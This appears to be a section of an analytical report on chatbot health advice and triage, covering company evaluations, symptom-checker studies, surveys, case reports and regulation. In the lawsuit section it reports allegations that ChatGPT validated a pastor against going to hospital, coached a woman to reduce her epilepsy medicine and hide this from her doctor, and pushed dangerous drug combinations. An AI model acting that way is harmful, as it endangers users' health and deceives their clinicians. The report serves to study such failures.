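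Outside researchers can study the messages themselves when the conversations are public. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 real health conversations, containing 25,000 user messages, from existing datasets. Some users left out important context, and some asked leading questions that can make a model agree with them. The conversations date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the replies don't show how current models respond. But the users' messages suggest that the omissions Bean and colleagues saw in their experiment also occur when people ask about their own health.

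How much people reveal also depends on the replies they get. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) cites research in which dermatologists secretly wrote the replies of a supposed chatbot. People sent more messages and answered more questions than they did with a language model. A chat record may therefore be incomplete partly because of how the chatbot replied.

### OpenAI's comparison with physicians

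For an evaluation it published in June 2026, OpenAI had physicians write replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these replies with those of several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies above those of both the physicians and the older models. It also found fewer cases in which GPT-5.5 Instant missed a red flag or a needed referral, failed to ask for missing context, or ignored local healthcare arrangements.

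These are the right errors to count, and comparing the model with physicians is more informative than scoring it on OpenAI's own scale. But the text of the announcement doesn't include the error rates for either. A model that missed red flags half as often as physicians would still be unsafe if the rates were 5% and 10% of replies, while at 0.05% and 0.10% the difference would hardly matter to a user choosing between the two.

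The mix of cases is also unclear. A representative sample of health conversations would contain few emergencies. If 1% of the 3,500 responses dealt with emergencies, there would be 35, divided among the physicians, GPT-5.5 Instant and at least two older models, or at most about nine each. A model that handled all nine correctly could still miss as many as a third of emergencies in general use. A sample with more emergencies would measure the miss rate more precisely but would no longer be representative.

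OpenAI grouped missed red flags with missed referrals and did not explain how it weighed their severity, so forgetting to suggest a routine eye test could count the same as telling someone with a stroke to rest. The physicians in the comparison also could not examine the patient or notice that someone was struggling to breathe, as they could have in a clinic.

### A 71% fall from an undisclosed rate

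OpenAI's other measurement comes from everyday use. Automated monitors check ChatGPT's health replies for possible factual errors, in traffic of billions of messages a week. OpenAI reported that the share of replies with at least one flagged error fell by 71% in two months.

The announcement's text does not give the starting rate of flagged errors, so a 71% fall could take it from 10% to 2.9%, or from 1% to 0.29%. Out of every billion replies, 29 million would still have a flagged error in the first case and 2.9 million in the second. The text also omits how many real errors the monitors miss and how many flagged replies are correct. If a monitor relies on a language model with the same gaps in knowledge as ChatGPT, it will tend to miss the errors ChatGPT is most likely to make.

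The fall may be due largely to better models, since GPT-5.5 Instant came out in May. But shorter replies would also lower the rate, because each would contain fewer statements that could be wrong. A change in what people ask could lower it too.

More importantly for triage, advice can be dangerous without containing a factual error. A factuality monitor may not flag a reply that correctly lists the causes of chest pain and then suggests a doctor's appointment on Monday. The 71% figure is good evidence that OpenAI is reducing one kind of error, but weak evidence about how often ChatGPT tells people with emergencies to wait.

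Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reported a similar claim from January, in which OpenAI said GPT-5 models were more likely to use hedging language and to refer people to professionals when needed. This claim also lacked a starting rate.

### What other companies have measured

More than 230 physicians from 24 countries contributed to the safety and clinical review of Microsoft's Copilot Health, Fortune reported. Microsoft also has a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. Both could help to prevent errors, but the certificate does not cover the accuracy of the company's medical advice, and the number of reviewers does not show how many problems they found.

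*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* describes Anthropic's analysis of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, about 639,000 of them from unique users. Roughly 6% involved personal guidance, where the user wanted a view on what to do next as well as information. Personal guidance covers much more than health, and the figures, like Microsoft's, describe the questions and not the quality of the answers.

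None of these figures shows whether ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Claude misses the fewest emergencies. A company could help make that comparison possible by publishing how many emergencies it tested, how many its model missed for each illness, and how many people without an emergency the model told to go to hospital. OpenAI already has physicians reviewing answers for missed red flags, so it may already have much of this data and mainly need to publish it.

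### What people plan to do after emergency advice

Makers of dedicated triage tools have gone further and asked users what they would do next. Chatbot companies could ask the same question, but the triage tools' results do not show how ChatGPT's users behave, because those tools are not general-purpose chatbots.

Infermedica runs Symptomate, a free public website that assesses symptoms. From January to August 2025, visitors could choose a traditional questionnaire or a chat with a language model. The model turned people's words into standard medical terms, but the same program chose the questions and recommended care in both versions. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) compared 100,533 completed questionnaires with 16,357 completed chats.

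The chats collected slightly more medical facts than the questionnaire, with a median of 36 compared with 32, but took about twice as long. Only 54% of people who started a chat finished it, compared with 73% for the questionnaire. Those who left the chat early got no final recommendation, which is a serious drawback if some of them had an emergency.

After receiving the advice, users could say in an optional survey what they intended to do. The table shows the share who planned to follow the recommendation.

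| Recommendation | Chat | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 85.4% | 61.9% |
| Routine appointment | 28.5% | 32.3% |
| Appointment within 24 hours | 30.6% | 33.1% |
| Emergency department | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| Ambulance | 11.5% | 4.9% |

The comparison between the two columns is weak because only 5.9% of questionnaire users answered the survey, compared with 31.2% of chat users, and people chose which version to use. Those who finished a long chat and then answered another question may have been unusually willing to take its advice.

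The differences between the rows are more striking, with people in both versions far more willing to accept advice to stay at home than advice to go to hospital. If users of general chatbots behave the same way, they would usually follow mistaken advice to stay at home but often not follow correct advice to go to the emergency department. In the hypothetical week, nine in ten people told to go in did so, which looks optimistic beside these figures.

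People who didn't follow the advice may still have sought care. Someone who was told to call an ambulance but got a lift to the hospital from a neighbour would count as not following it. No clinician reviewed the cases, so some of the people who ignored emergency advice may have been right to do so.

### From intentions to actual visits

*From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) examined both the care people planned to get and what they did. From November 2023 to October 2024, the researchers followed 1,470 adults who used Ada, a dedicated symptom checker, in the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private healthcare network. Before the assessment and again after reading Ada's report, participants said what care they planned to get. The researchers then searched CUF's records for visits in the next 14 days and emailed a survey to people with no recorded visit.

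A third of the participants changed their plans immediately after reading the report, and the share who were unsure what to do fell from 12.6% to 5.0%. The researchers could establish what 721 people eventually did, and the table covers the 717 of them who had also stated their original plan.

| Level of care | Planned before the assessment | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Home or pharmacist | 7.7% | 6.8% |
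| Primary care | 16.3% | 42.1% |
| Specialist | 49.7% | 29.8% |
| Emergency department | 13.4% | 21.2% |
| Unsure | 13.0% | – |

The main change was from specialists to primary care. Cotte and colleagues also refer to reduced emergency visits in their discussion, but in their data more people went to an emergency department than had planned to. Of the 152 who went, 93 had planned something else. Some of them may have needed the warning, since people who had not intended to go made 54 of the 95 emergency visits that physicians considered appropriate.

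The physicians also judged whether each person had chosen a suitable level of care. Among people who did not go to an emergency department and had enough medical notes to judge, the share with a suitable choice rose from 29.8% for the original plans to 64.4% for actual visits. Most of this improvement came after people had read the report, because in a nearly identical group the report alone raised the share of suitable plans only from 30.0% to 35.3%. Participants then saw buttons for booking a video consultation or an appointment, which may have influenced them more than the medical advice.

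### How safe was it to skip the emergency department?

Of the 96 people who had planned an emergency visit, 37 chose other care. Physicians could judge 29 of these decisions and considered 27 safe. Of the other two patients, one had pneumonia and one had a suspected broken wrist. Ada had recommended emergency care for both, but they went elsewhere.

As a further check, Cotte and colleagues report that only 5 of the 207 people who moved to less urgent care (2.4%) later needed observation in an emergency department. This offers limited reassurance about people who had planned to go to the emergency department, because they made up only 37 of the 207. The rest moved down from other levels of care, for example by seeing a family doctor instead of a specialist. If all five came from the group of 37, the rate for that group would be 13.5%, and if none did, it would be zero.

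The study was least informative about people who stayed at home. Physicians could not judge the cases of the 50 people known to have done so, because there were no medical notes, and the researchers did not know what another 749 participants had done. CUF's records miss many hospital admissions, because the network requires a large deposit and patients often go to public hospitals instead. The results could therefore omit a person who stayed at home with appendicitis and later had surgery in a public hospital.

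The study also had no control group, so some people may have changed their plans because they felt better or worse. Participants, only 4% of those invited, had to agree to share their report with a CUF doctor, which made the group unusually likely to seek care. In the wider group of Ada app users, the share planning to stay at home rose from 13.7% to 16.9% after the assessment, but nobody checked whether those people were right.

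General-purpose chatbots might affect decisions less than dedicated tools do. Cotte and colleagues cite an experiment by Kopka and colleagues in which 27% of lay people changed their view of how urgent a case was after using a dedicated tool, compared with 17% after using a general-purpose model. The general-purpose model tested is probably out of date.

### Four weeks of diaries

*More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 patients in China who were using general-purpose chatbots for continuing health problems. They used ChatGPT and Chinese models such as Doubao and DeepSeek, and some also used specialised health chatbots. For four weeks, the patients kept diaries of their contacts with chatbots and clinicians, and each was then interviewed.

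The diaries contain 587 entries about consultations. Of these, 478 involved only a chatbot, 80 involved both a chatbot and a clinician, and 29 involved only a clinician. These proportions probably exaggerate normal use of chatbots, because the researchers paid $1.50 for each entry but nothing for days without a consultation, and asking a chatbot was the easiest way to have a consultation to report.

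One woman asked two chatbots about an inflamed ear. Both warned her that the problem could be serious and recommended an examination, and she went to hospital. She had a perforated eardrum and saw clinicians 13 times during the study. Another participant had a fever that remained unexplained after blood tests, and went through a chatbot's list of possible causes, ruling them out one by one. A third consulted a chatbot every day while recovering from surgery for an ectopic pregnancy.

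In these cases, people used chatbots before seeing a doctor, to decide whether to go, and afterwards, to decide whether to go back. A study of only the first message would miss the later decisions, such as whether new pain after surgery needs attention.

Everyone who joined the study expected to make several medical visits in the coming month, but three made none. One was a 21-year-old with chest pain and palpitations. The visit counts can't show whether a chatbot reassured her, her symptoms eased, or she could not get an appointment.

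The 25 participants were also far from typical. Twenty-one were women, their average age was 25, and nearly all had a university degree. The researchers excluded ten other people whose entries were too short or irrelevant. Cao and colleagues can therefore show how chatbots became part of some patients' care, but not how often chatbots delay care.

### Linking conversations to medical records

To measure how often chatbots miss emergencies in everyday use, researchers would need to link conversations to later visits and diagnoses. Nobody appears to have published such a study of a general-purpose chatbot used at home. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reviewed 286 articles, of which 184 evaluated chatbots' answers and only ten concerned symptom assessment and self-care.

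Privacy is one obstacle. Microsoft removed identifying details before analysing its conversations, which protects users but prevents anyone from matching a conversation to a hospital visit. Earlier tools had the same problem. *Use Characteristics and Triage Acuity of a Digital Symptom Checker* describes one that Sutter Health, a Californian hospital group, introduced in 2019. Its assessments were anonymous, so researchers could not connect them to the group's patient records.

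Linking conversations to medical records is feasible with consent. Chen and colleagues connected chatbot logs to hospital records in Sichuan, and the English study of NHS 111 linked telephone advice to emergency attendance. Some Health in ChatGPT accounts with connected records may already contain both a conversation about a symptom and the diagnosis that followed. But people who connect their records are likely to have a regular doctor, and may not represent those who rely on a chatbot because they don't have one.

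Researchers could ask a random sample of users who describe a new symptom for permission to follow them. They would record the chatbot's recommendation, then search health records for visits, admissions and deaths over the next 30 days. Clinicians who did not know the outcome would read each conversation and judge how urgent the symptom was. If 1% of the symptoms were emergencies, 50,000 conversations would include about 500 emergencies, enough to estimate a miss rate of 5% to within two percentage points.

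The follow-up would have to include people who never saw a doctor. Otherwise it would have the same weakness as the Portuguese study, in which people who stayed at home had no notes to judge.

Such a study would show whether the advice was right, but not whether it changed what people did. As Bob Wachter, chair of the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, said in Axios' *Future of Health Care*, "The question is without it, what would you have done?" Answering that requires a comparison group. A company could randomly vary the replies, for example by starting half of them with questions about red flags, and compare how soon people with emergencies reached hospital. This would be easier to justify than withholding the chatbot, but it would compare two versions of a chatbot rather than using one with not using one.

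### Natural experiments

Researchers can sometimes learn from a sudden change in access that they did not arrange, such as ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In an early attempt, *People do not seem to be using ChatGPT to replace doctors*, Hedrih (2023) reported that Google searches for "Physician" and "Hospital" did not fall in the months after the release. But far fewer people used chatbots then, and someone can search for a hospital without going to one or go without searching.

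Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 offered a better opportunity, because researchers could have compared emergency visits in Italy with those in neighbouring countries. Economists used the ban to study programmers' output. Researchers could now make similar comparisons using long outages and the staggered launch of health features in different countries.

The effect on total visits would be hard to detect. If 2% of the people who would normally come to an emergency department asked a chatbot first, and it persuaded one in ten of them to stay at home, a department with 1,000 visits a week would have two fewer. That change would be too small to distinguish from normal weekly variation. Needless visits by other users could also offset the missing ones, so the total could stay the same even as care became worse.

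A measure of delays in seeking care would be more useful than a count of visits. Researchers could check whether the share of appendicitis patients who arrive with an already burst appendix changes when a chatbot becomes available or stops working.

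## Surveys and case reports of skipped or delayed care

Evidence on whether chatbots lead people to skip or delay care comes mainly from user surveys and accounts of individual patients, because there are no records linking chatbot conversations to later medical visits.

### Fourteen per cent of which users?

The most direct survey evidence comes from the polling company Gallup and West Health, a group of non-profits that works on healthcare costs for older Americans. They surveyed 5,660 US adults between 27 October and 22 December 2025. According to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), 25% of adults, or more than 66 million people, had used AI for health information or advice. Among people who had done so in the past 30 days, 14% said it had led them not to see a provider they would otherwise have seen. West Health estimated that this represented about 14 million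 people.

But 14% of 66 million is only about 9 million. The 14 million figure is higher because the 14% applies to a larger group. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* lists 2,407 respondents to the question about skipped visits, or 43% of the sample. Answers on specific topics also imply a larger group. Among recent users, 58% had used AI for information about physical symptoms, compared with 23% of all adults in West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about*. Recent users must therefore be about 40% of adults, or roughly 100 million people, and 14% of that group is 14 million.

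The projection is therefore sound, but the figures behind it seem to conflict, because the people who used AI for health in the past month can't outnumber those who have ever done so. West Health did not explain this in its announcement. Some people probably answered no to a general question about using AI for health, then yes when asked about diet or the side effects of a medicine. The discrepancy can easily confuse readers of news coverage. In *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance*, Swenson and Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press that about a quarter of adults had used AI for health in the past 30 days, and applying the 14% to that share gives 9 million.

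"AI" here also covers more than chatbots. West Health-Gallup's *Types of AI tools used for health-related information (last 30 days)* lists search-engine summaries, wearable devices, fitness apps and symptom checkers as possible answers. Raynes and Maese reported in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 61% of recent users had used a general chatbot and 55% an AI tool within a web search. Some of the 14 million may have skipped a visit after reading a summary in their search results.

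A strength of the survey is that it asked about care people would have received without the AI, in the words "a healthcare provider you otherwise would have seen". But the answer is the respondent's guess about what would have happened. The question also doesn't cover what the symptom was, whether the AI advised staying at home or the person inferred it, or what happened afterwards.

West Health also announced that 84% of recent users "still saw a healthcare provider". This appears to be the share who answered no to the same question. If so, some of them may not have seen a provider, because people with no visit to skip, such as a healthy person asking about protein in lentils, would also answer no.

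### People who had no visit to skip

Among recent users, 27% said they turned to AI partly because they didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit, 14% because they were unable to pay, and 16% because they couldn't reach a provider. Being unable to pay was a reason for 32% of users in households earning under $24,000 a year and 2% of those in households earning $180,000 or more.

People who couldn't have afforded a visit should answer no to the question about skipping one, since they wouldn't have gone anyway. The 14% therefore leaves out many people whose only adviser is a chatbot. They may benefit most from good advice, but bad advice could still harm them by persuading them not to borrow money for a visit or go to an emergency department.

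### Four in ten did not follow up

KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026. In the previous year, 32% had used AI for health advice, including 29% who had asked about physical health and 16% about mental health. Of all these users, 41% said a major reason was to look up information before deciding whether to see a provider. Sixteen per cent of all adults, more than half of those who had asked about physical health, had used AI to help decide whether to seek care.

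The poll also asked whether users later followed up with a professional. The table sets the answers beside the Gallup result.

| What people reported | Period | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped a visit they would otherwise have made, because of AI (West Health-Gallup) | 30 days | 2,407 | 14% |
| Did not follow up with a provider after asking about physical health (KFF) | One year | 407 | about 42% |
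| Did not follow up with a mental health professional after asking about mental health (KFF) | One year | 234 | about 58% |

The 42% includes people whose sore throat cleared up, people who wanted to understand a result their doctor had already discussed with them, and people who had no doctor to call, so it is not a rate of skipped care. It is also less precise, with a margin of error of six percentage points. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* reported that these users "never followed up", which is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean neglect.

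Among adults under 30, 21% had asked AI about physical health and not followed up with a provider, about twice the share of older adults. In total, 36% of this age group had asked, so about 58% of those who asked did not follow up. Young adults are generally healthier, so many may not have needed to. But 38% of AI health users under 30 said a major reason they used AI was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over.

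People also fail to follow up with a doctor after getting health information from social media. In a later KFF poll, only 36% of adults who used social media this way said they followed up at least most of the time. The wording is too different for a direct comparison with AI users, but people who don't ask a chatbot may take advice from a stranger's video instead.

In a newer survey, YouGov questioned 2,494 US adults from 15 to 17 July 2026 and found that 8% had turned first to AI tools for health information in the last three months, compared with 24% for search engines and 22% for healthcare professionals. In Gen Z, the youngest group, 14% used AI to decide whether they needed professional advice. All three surveys are American, and financial reasons would probably matter less where seeing a doctor is free.

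### What a skipped visit can mean

Gallup would record the same answer from everyone who truthfully said they skipped a visit because of AI, whether skipping it helped them, made no difference or put them in danger. One person might have a cold, read that antibiotics would not help, and save a fee while freeing the appointment for someone else. Another might have mild back pain, do some exercises and recover just as he would have after seeing a doctor. A third might be getting breathless on the stairs and read that the cause is probably poor fitness, when she has a blood clot in her lung.

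The number of people harmed depends on how common the third case is. If one in 1,000 of the 14 million had something dangerous that a visit would have caught, that would be 14,000 people in a month, and one in 100 would be 140,000. The survey provides no evidence for choosing between these rates.

Asking the respondents wouldn't fully settle it. The woman with the clot may believe the advice was right until she collapses, which could happen after the survey closes. People who die after skipping a visit can't answer a questionnaire, and those in intensive care are unlikely to. Surveys therefore tend to miss the worst outcomes but include plenty of people who waited a week and felt fine.

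National totals can also miss skipped or delayed care. About 80% of adults in the KFF poll had sought health information or advice from a professional in the past year, which Swenson and Sanders wrote suggests that AI hasn't stopped people from seeking professional care. But that 80% would include a man who had a check-up in March and ignored chest pain in October.

Surveys also need to count visits that people made only because of AI. Gallup asked whether AI had kept people from a visit, but its published questions do not cover this opposite effect. The closest substitute is in West Health-Gallup's *Outcomes of using AI for healthcare information*, where 22% said that an AI tool had helped them catch a health issue earlier, 59% said it hadn't and 19% weren't sure. In addition, 19% said AI had helped them avoid an unnecessary test or procedure, and 11% had received advice they thought was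 unsafe.

The 22% and 14% figures don't show that AI does more good than harm, because the question about catching problems covers any time in the past, while the one about skipping care covers 30 days. Patients also can't easily judge either outcome. An "issue" caught early could be a melanoma or a harmless mole, and someone who avoids a scan rarely learns what it would have shown.

### Five cases of harm

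Unlike surveys, individual cases can show what the person asked, what the chatbot answered and what happened next, though some show more than others. The table shows which model the person used in each of five cases and what outsiders can see of the conversation.

| Case | Conversation open to outsiders | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke-like episode, Switzerland | The question and much of the reply, in a medical journal | GPT-3.5 |
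| Bromide poisoning, United States | None | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, inferred from the dates |
| Blood clots in the lungs, Florida | Passages quoted in a lawsuit | GPT-4o |
| Death from a seizure, Seattle | Passages quoted in the press | ChatGPT, before the current versions |
| Fatal overdose, United States | One side's description in a lawsuit | ChatGPT, as it was in 2025 |

### A warning of stroke mistaken for an after-effect

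*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes the oldest and best-documented case, that of a 63-year-old man who had episodes of double vision in the days after a catheter procedure for an irregular heartbeat. He was having a transient ischaemic attack, a brief stroke-like episode that can come before a full stroke.

The man first called the doctor who had performed the procedure. The doctor said the symptoms were a harmless after-effect but told him to contact a GP or go to the emergency department if they came back. When they did, he asked ChatGPT, "Is it possible to have visual disturbance after catheter ablation?" ChatGPT replied that it was possible and usually passed quickly. He stayed at home. About 24 hours later, after a third episode, he called an ambulance. Doctors found numbness and clumsiness in his left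 hand, which resolved within an hour of his admission to the stroke unit. He went home two days later with no lasting damage.

The printed reply lists medication, blood pressure and nerve irritation as possible causes but leaves out stroke. That was a serious omission, though the reply also told him to tell his doctor about any visual disturbance. Saenger and colleagues later reworded the question to say that he had the symptoms and to ask whether they could mean a stroke. ChatGPT then urged immediate care if the symptoms were sudden or severe. The original question was general, and ChatGPT did not ask whether he was having symptoms at that moment.

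"Caused by ChatGPT" overstates the chatbot's role. The man already suspected a stroke, and he told the doctors he had hoped for a milder explanation that would save him a trip to hospital. His own doctor had reassured him first, and he disregarded the instruction about what to do if the symptoms returned. He was frightened and already wanted to avoid the hospital, and the chatbot gave him a reason to do so. He later called its answer "valuable, precise and understandable" and the doctors' explanation "partly incomprehensible".

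### Bromide in place of table salt

The bromide case is better known but provides less information about chatbots. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who had replaced table salt, sodium chloride, with sodium bromide that he bought online. After three months, he went to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His blood bromide level was more than 230 times the upper limit of normal. He developed hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital.

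The man said he had read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride. His doctors never saw the conversation, but they thought the reply had probably concerned another use, such as cleaning. They asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride and got an answer that included bromide. The answer included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible but doesn't establish what reply he received, since replies vary and depend on earlier messages.

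Several other factors contributed. He ate an extremely restricted vegetarian diet, distilled his own water and had set out to remove chloride from his food as a personal experiment, inspired by his college nutrition studies. Later coverage omitted some of this context. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* stated as fact that the chatbot had suggested the swap, and Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticised a *New York Post* headline for sensationalising the report.

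There is also no sign that ChatGPT discouraged this man from seeing a doctor. The case involves an error of commission and is weak evidence about delayed care.

### A pastor told to rest

The 2026 cases come from lawsuits against OpenAI, so the accounts are allegations. The patients' lawyers chose which passages to quote, and the full conversations could make those replies look better or worse.

Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued on 22 July, according to *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), a Reuters report published by ARY News. He says that when he had recurrent dizzy spells in 2025, GPT-4o recommended that he stay at home and limit his movement. When he mentioned tenderness in his groin, it allegedly replied that this was probably nothing dangerous. The next day he was in hospital with a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an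 artery in the lung.

If the quotations are fair, a lawsuit against OpenAI contains the clearest known example of a chatbot talking someone out of care. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT told a pastor his condition would merit professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes, according to Quartz (2026). When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it reportedly answered that most people "simply don't understand" (NeuronFeed, *OpenAI faces lawsuit over ChatGPT health advice that nearly killed pastor*).

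According to the complaint itself, ChatGPT advised Winters to consult a professional earlier in the conversations but later stopped doing so. A test that sends one message would have recorded the early, safer replies. The change fits the experiments described earlier, in which models gave way as a user kept pressing, but nobody outside the case can see what Winters wrote between the earlier and later replies.

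It is less clear how the advice harmed Winters. According to FindLaw, he said he had serious symptoms of an embolism for six weeks, which ChatGPT attributed to something else. That would mean the chatbot missed an emergency already under way. FindLaw also reported that one of his doctors allegedly said sitting in a recliner for so long had caused the embolism, in which case the chatbot's advice created the emergency. Both explanations may be partly true if small clots came before a large one, but confirming this would require his medical records.

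OpenAI's spokesperson replied that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that blaming people's decisions on chatbots alone oversimplifies the problem. Winters had other sources of advice, including test results, diagnoses and friends who urged him to go to hospital. But it is especially important for a chatbot to keep advising someone to see a doctor when they consult it about dizziness for months.

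### Epilepsy medicine and an overdose

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, died of a seizure after ChatGPT coached her on reducing her epilepsy medicine, according to a lawsuit her family filed on 27 October. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) draws on messages published by the *New York Times*. In one exchange, which seems to have concerned an antidepressant rather than the epilepsy medicine, Wan asked whether she could cut her pills without telling the doctor. ChatGPT's answer was that she could, and that this was a common form of "self-initiated dosage adjustment". Several medical professionals told the newspaper they had never heard the term.

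Wan's epilepsy was already severe. Her medicine had become less effective around 2021, and she was having seizures almost daily. She rarely left home, sent ChatGPT more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025 and lost her job late that year. Even a well-treated patient with epilepsy that severe can die of a seizure, so her death alone doesn't prove that the lower dose killed her.

The most serious allegation for triage is that ChatGPT later told her to hide the plan from her doctor and to continue with it even when she had seizures. Gueta (2026) reported this claim by the family in *Don't Tell the Doctor*, a Hebrew article for the Israeli news site ynet. A seizure during a dose reduction is a red flag, and hiding the plan would have left her doctor, the person most likely to act on it, uninformed. OpenAI responded that newer versions are better at identifying situations that need urgent attention.

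Sam Nelson's parents filed a lawsuit in May blaming ChatGPT for his death in 2025 from a combination of alcohol, the sedative Xanax and kratom, a plant-based drug. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* quotes the complaint as saying that the model pushed "increasingly dangerous amounts and combinations of drugs". The family's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project also say it failed to recognise the physical signs that he was dying and did not recommend medical attention. Whether better advice could have saved him depends on how early he described those signs and whether he could still have acted on a reply.

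### When a chatbot sends someone to care

Reports of chatbots helping people get urgent care need the same checks. The account described earlier, of the woman who went to hospital after suddenly losing her vision, comes from OpenAI, which could choose it from a vast number of conversations. Readers would need the conversation, the name of the model and the hospital's findings to assess it as they can the Swiss case.

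It is also unclear how much the chatbot helped. Sudden loss of vision is a well-known warning sign, and a search engine or a telephone nurse would probably have given the same advice. The chatbot still made some difference if her family, who had blamed fatigue, would not have asked anyone else.

The woman in the Chinese diary study who had a perforated eardrum might well have gone to hospital even without the chatbots' advice, since everyone in that study already expected to make several medical visits. A delay of a day or two would also have mattered far less than with a stroke.

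Cases of harm and cases of benefit become public in different ways. Injured patients can sue, and doctors write up unusual poisonings. A person who goes to hospital in time because of a chatbot has no one to sue, and her doctors see an ordinary patient who arrived promptly. Companies have good reason to look for such people, but no reason to publish cases in which the reply made no difference. The number of published harms therefore can't be meaningfully compared with the number of published benefits.

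### Why cases give no rate

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen. The Swiss report documents that GPT-3.5 omitted stroke from its reply to a man who was having warning signs of one. It also suggests that chatbots could prevent this failure by asking whether the user has the symptom now. Developers can give current models the man's question to see whether they still make the mistake. The lawsuits could become as informative if the full conversations are made public in court.

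Case reports can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many similar cases went unreported and how many people asked similar questions safely, and neither number is available. Five known cases would mean 50 in all if one delay in ten becomes public, but half a million if only one in 100,000 does. Cases may go unreported because a doctor treating a stroke patient who arrived late may never ask about chatbots, and the patient may be too embarrassed or too ill to mention using one.

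Coincidence is another difficulty. In a year, 29% of US adults ask AI about their physical health, so many people who have a stroke will have consulted a chatbot beforehand, even if chatbots do not affect when anyone goes to hospital. Some of them will have received a reassuring answer about something unrelated, such as a sore knee.

Hospitals could gather better evidence without waiting for the chatbot companies. Staff could ask every patient with a stroke or heart attack whether they had consulted a chatbot between the first symptom and their arrival, and request a copy of the conversation. Comparing chatbot users with other patients would be misleading, because people who are already hesitating, like the man in Switzerland, are more likely to consult one. It would be fairer to compare users who were advised to go at once with users who were advised to wait, after allowing for how alarming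 their messages were. Relatives would have to answer for patients who had died or could no longer speak.

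## Safeguards, regulation and legal action

OpenAI responded to the lawsuit over Bowen Wan's death by pointing to its newer models, but retraining is only one safeguard. Companies can also act just before a conversation, during it and after sending a reply.

| Safeguard | Where it acts | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Training on physicians' feedback | On the model, before release | OpenAI's physician panel found fewer missed red flags in GPT-5.5 Instant's replies than in older models', but OpenAI gave no rates |
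| System instructions | In text the company adds before the user's message | A short safety instruction raised the scores of 10 of 11 models in CARE-Bench |
| Separate detectors | During the conversation, outside the model's reply | ChatGPT's crisis banner appeared in 18% of responses in the Mount Sinai test |
| Terms of use and disclaimers | On users' expectations and the company's legal position | Warning cards lowered trust in one experiment but did not make people surer when to rely on a chatbot |
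| Monitoring | On replies that users have already received | OpenAI reported a 71% fall in replies flagged for factual errors, from an undisclosed rate |

System instructions are the quickest safeguard to change, because new wording can reach every user at once, but that also means a bad change can do harm quickly. The instructions that Fraile Navarro and colleagues added raised one model's score but lowered another's. Companies therefore have as much reason to repeat their safety tests when they edit these instructions as when they release a new model.

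A user who argues with a chatbot may weaken its advice, but this need not affect a separate detector. However, a detector responds only to the dangers its developers chose, so one that displays a suicide-prevention banner would not help with asthma. OpenAI's protections for teenagers have a similar gap. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) lists safeguards against self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit content, as well as reminders to take a break, but none of these would help a 15-year-old work out whether a stomach ache is appendicitis.

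All the evidence in the table concerns what chatbots write or what users think of them. None of it shows that a safeguard got more people with emergencies to hospital. *Keeping Patients First*, an OpenAI policy paper from April 2026, does cite a study of patients' behaviour, which covered more than 155,000 adults eligible for PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection. Those who used a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology started the medicine at three times the rate of those who didn't. But the study is weak evidence about triage, because people who chose to use the chatbot may have been keener on treatment to begin with, and it gave standard information and reminders about a single medicine.

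### Why the maker's intention matters

Under US law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a product as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The definition depends on intention because almost anything can have a medical use. A search engine, for example, can suggest a diagnosis even though it is not made for that purpose. The same language model could be a device when a company sells it as a symptom checker but not when the company sells it as a general assistant.

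OpenAI says its health product is not for diagnosis or treatment. Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that this disclaimer doesn't settle whether the product is legally a medical device. The FDA may infer how a maker intends its product to be used from any relevant source, including the product's design and what the company knows about how customers use it. OpenAI knows that customers ask health questions, since it publishes counts of those who do, and it advertises GPT-5.5 Instant as better at recognising when someone may need urgent care.

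Martin and Peile are less convincing when they treat the lack of barriers to medical questions as evidence of intention. Search engines have no such barriers either, and a chatbot that refused every question about symptoms would not help someone having a stroke.

In practice, the FDA has not regulated general chatbots. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots did not fall under the agency's purview. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

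### The FDA's 2026 guidance

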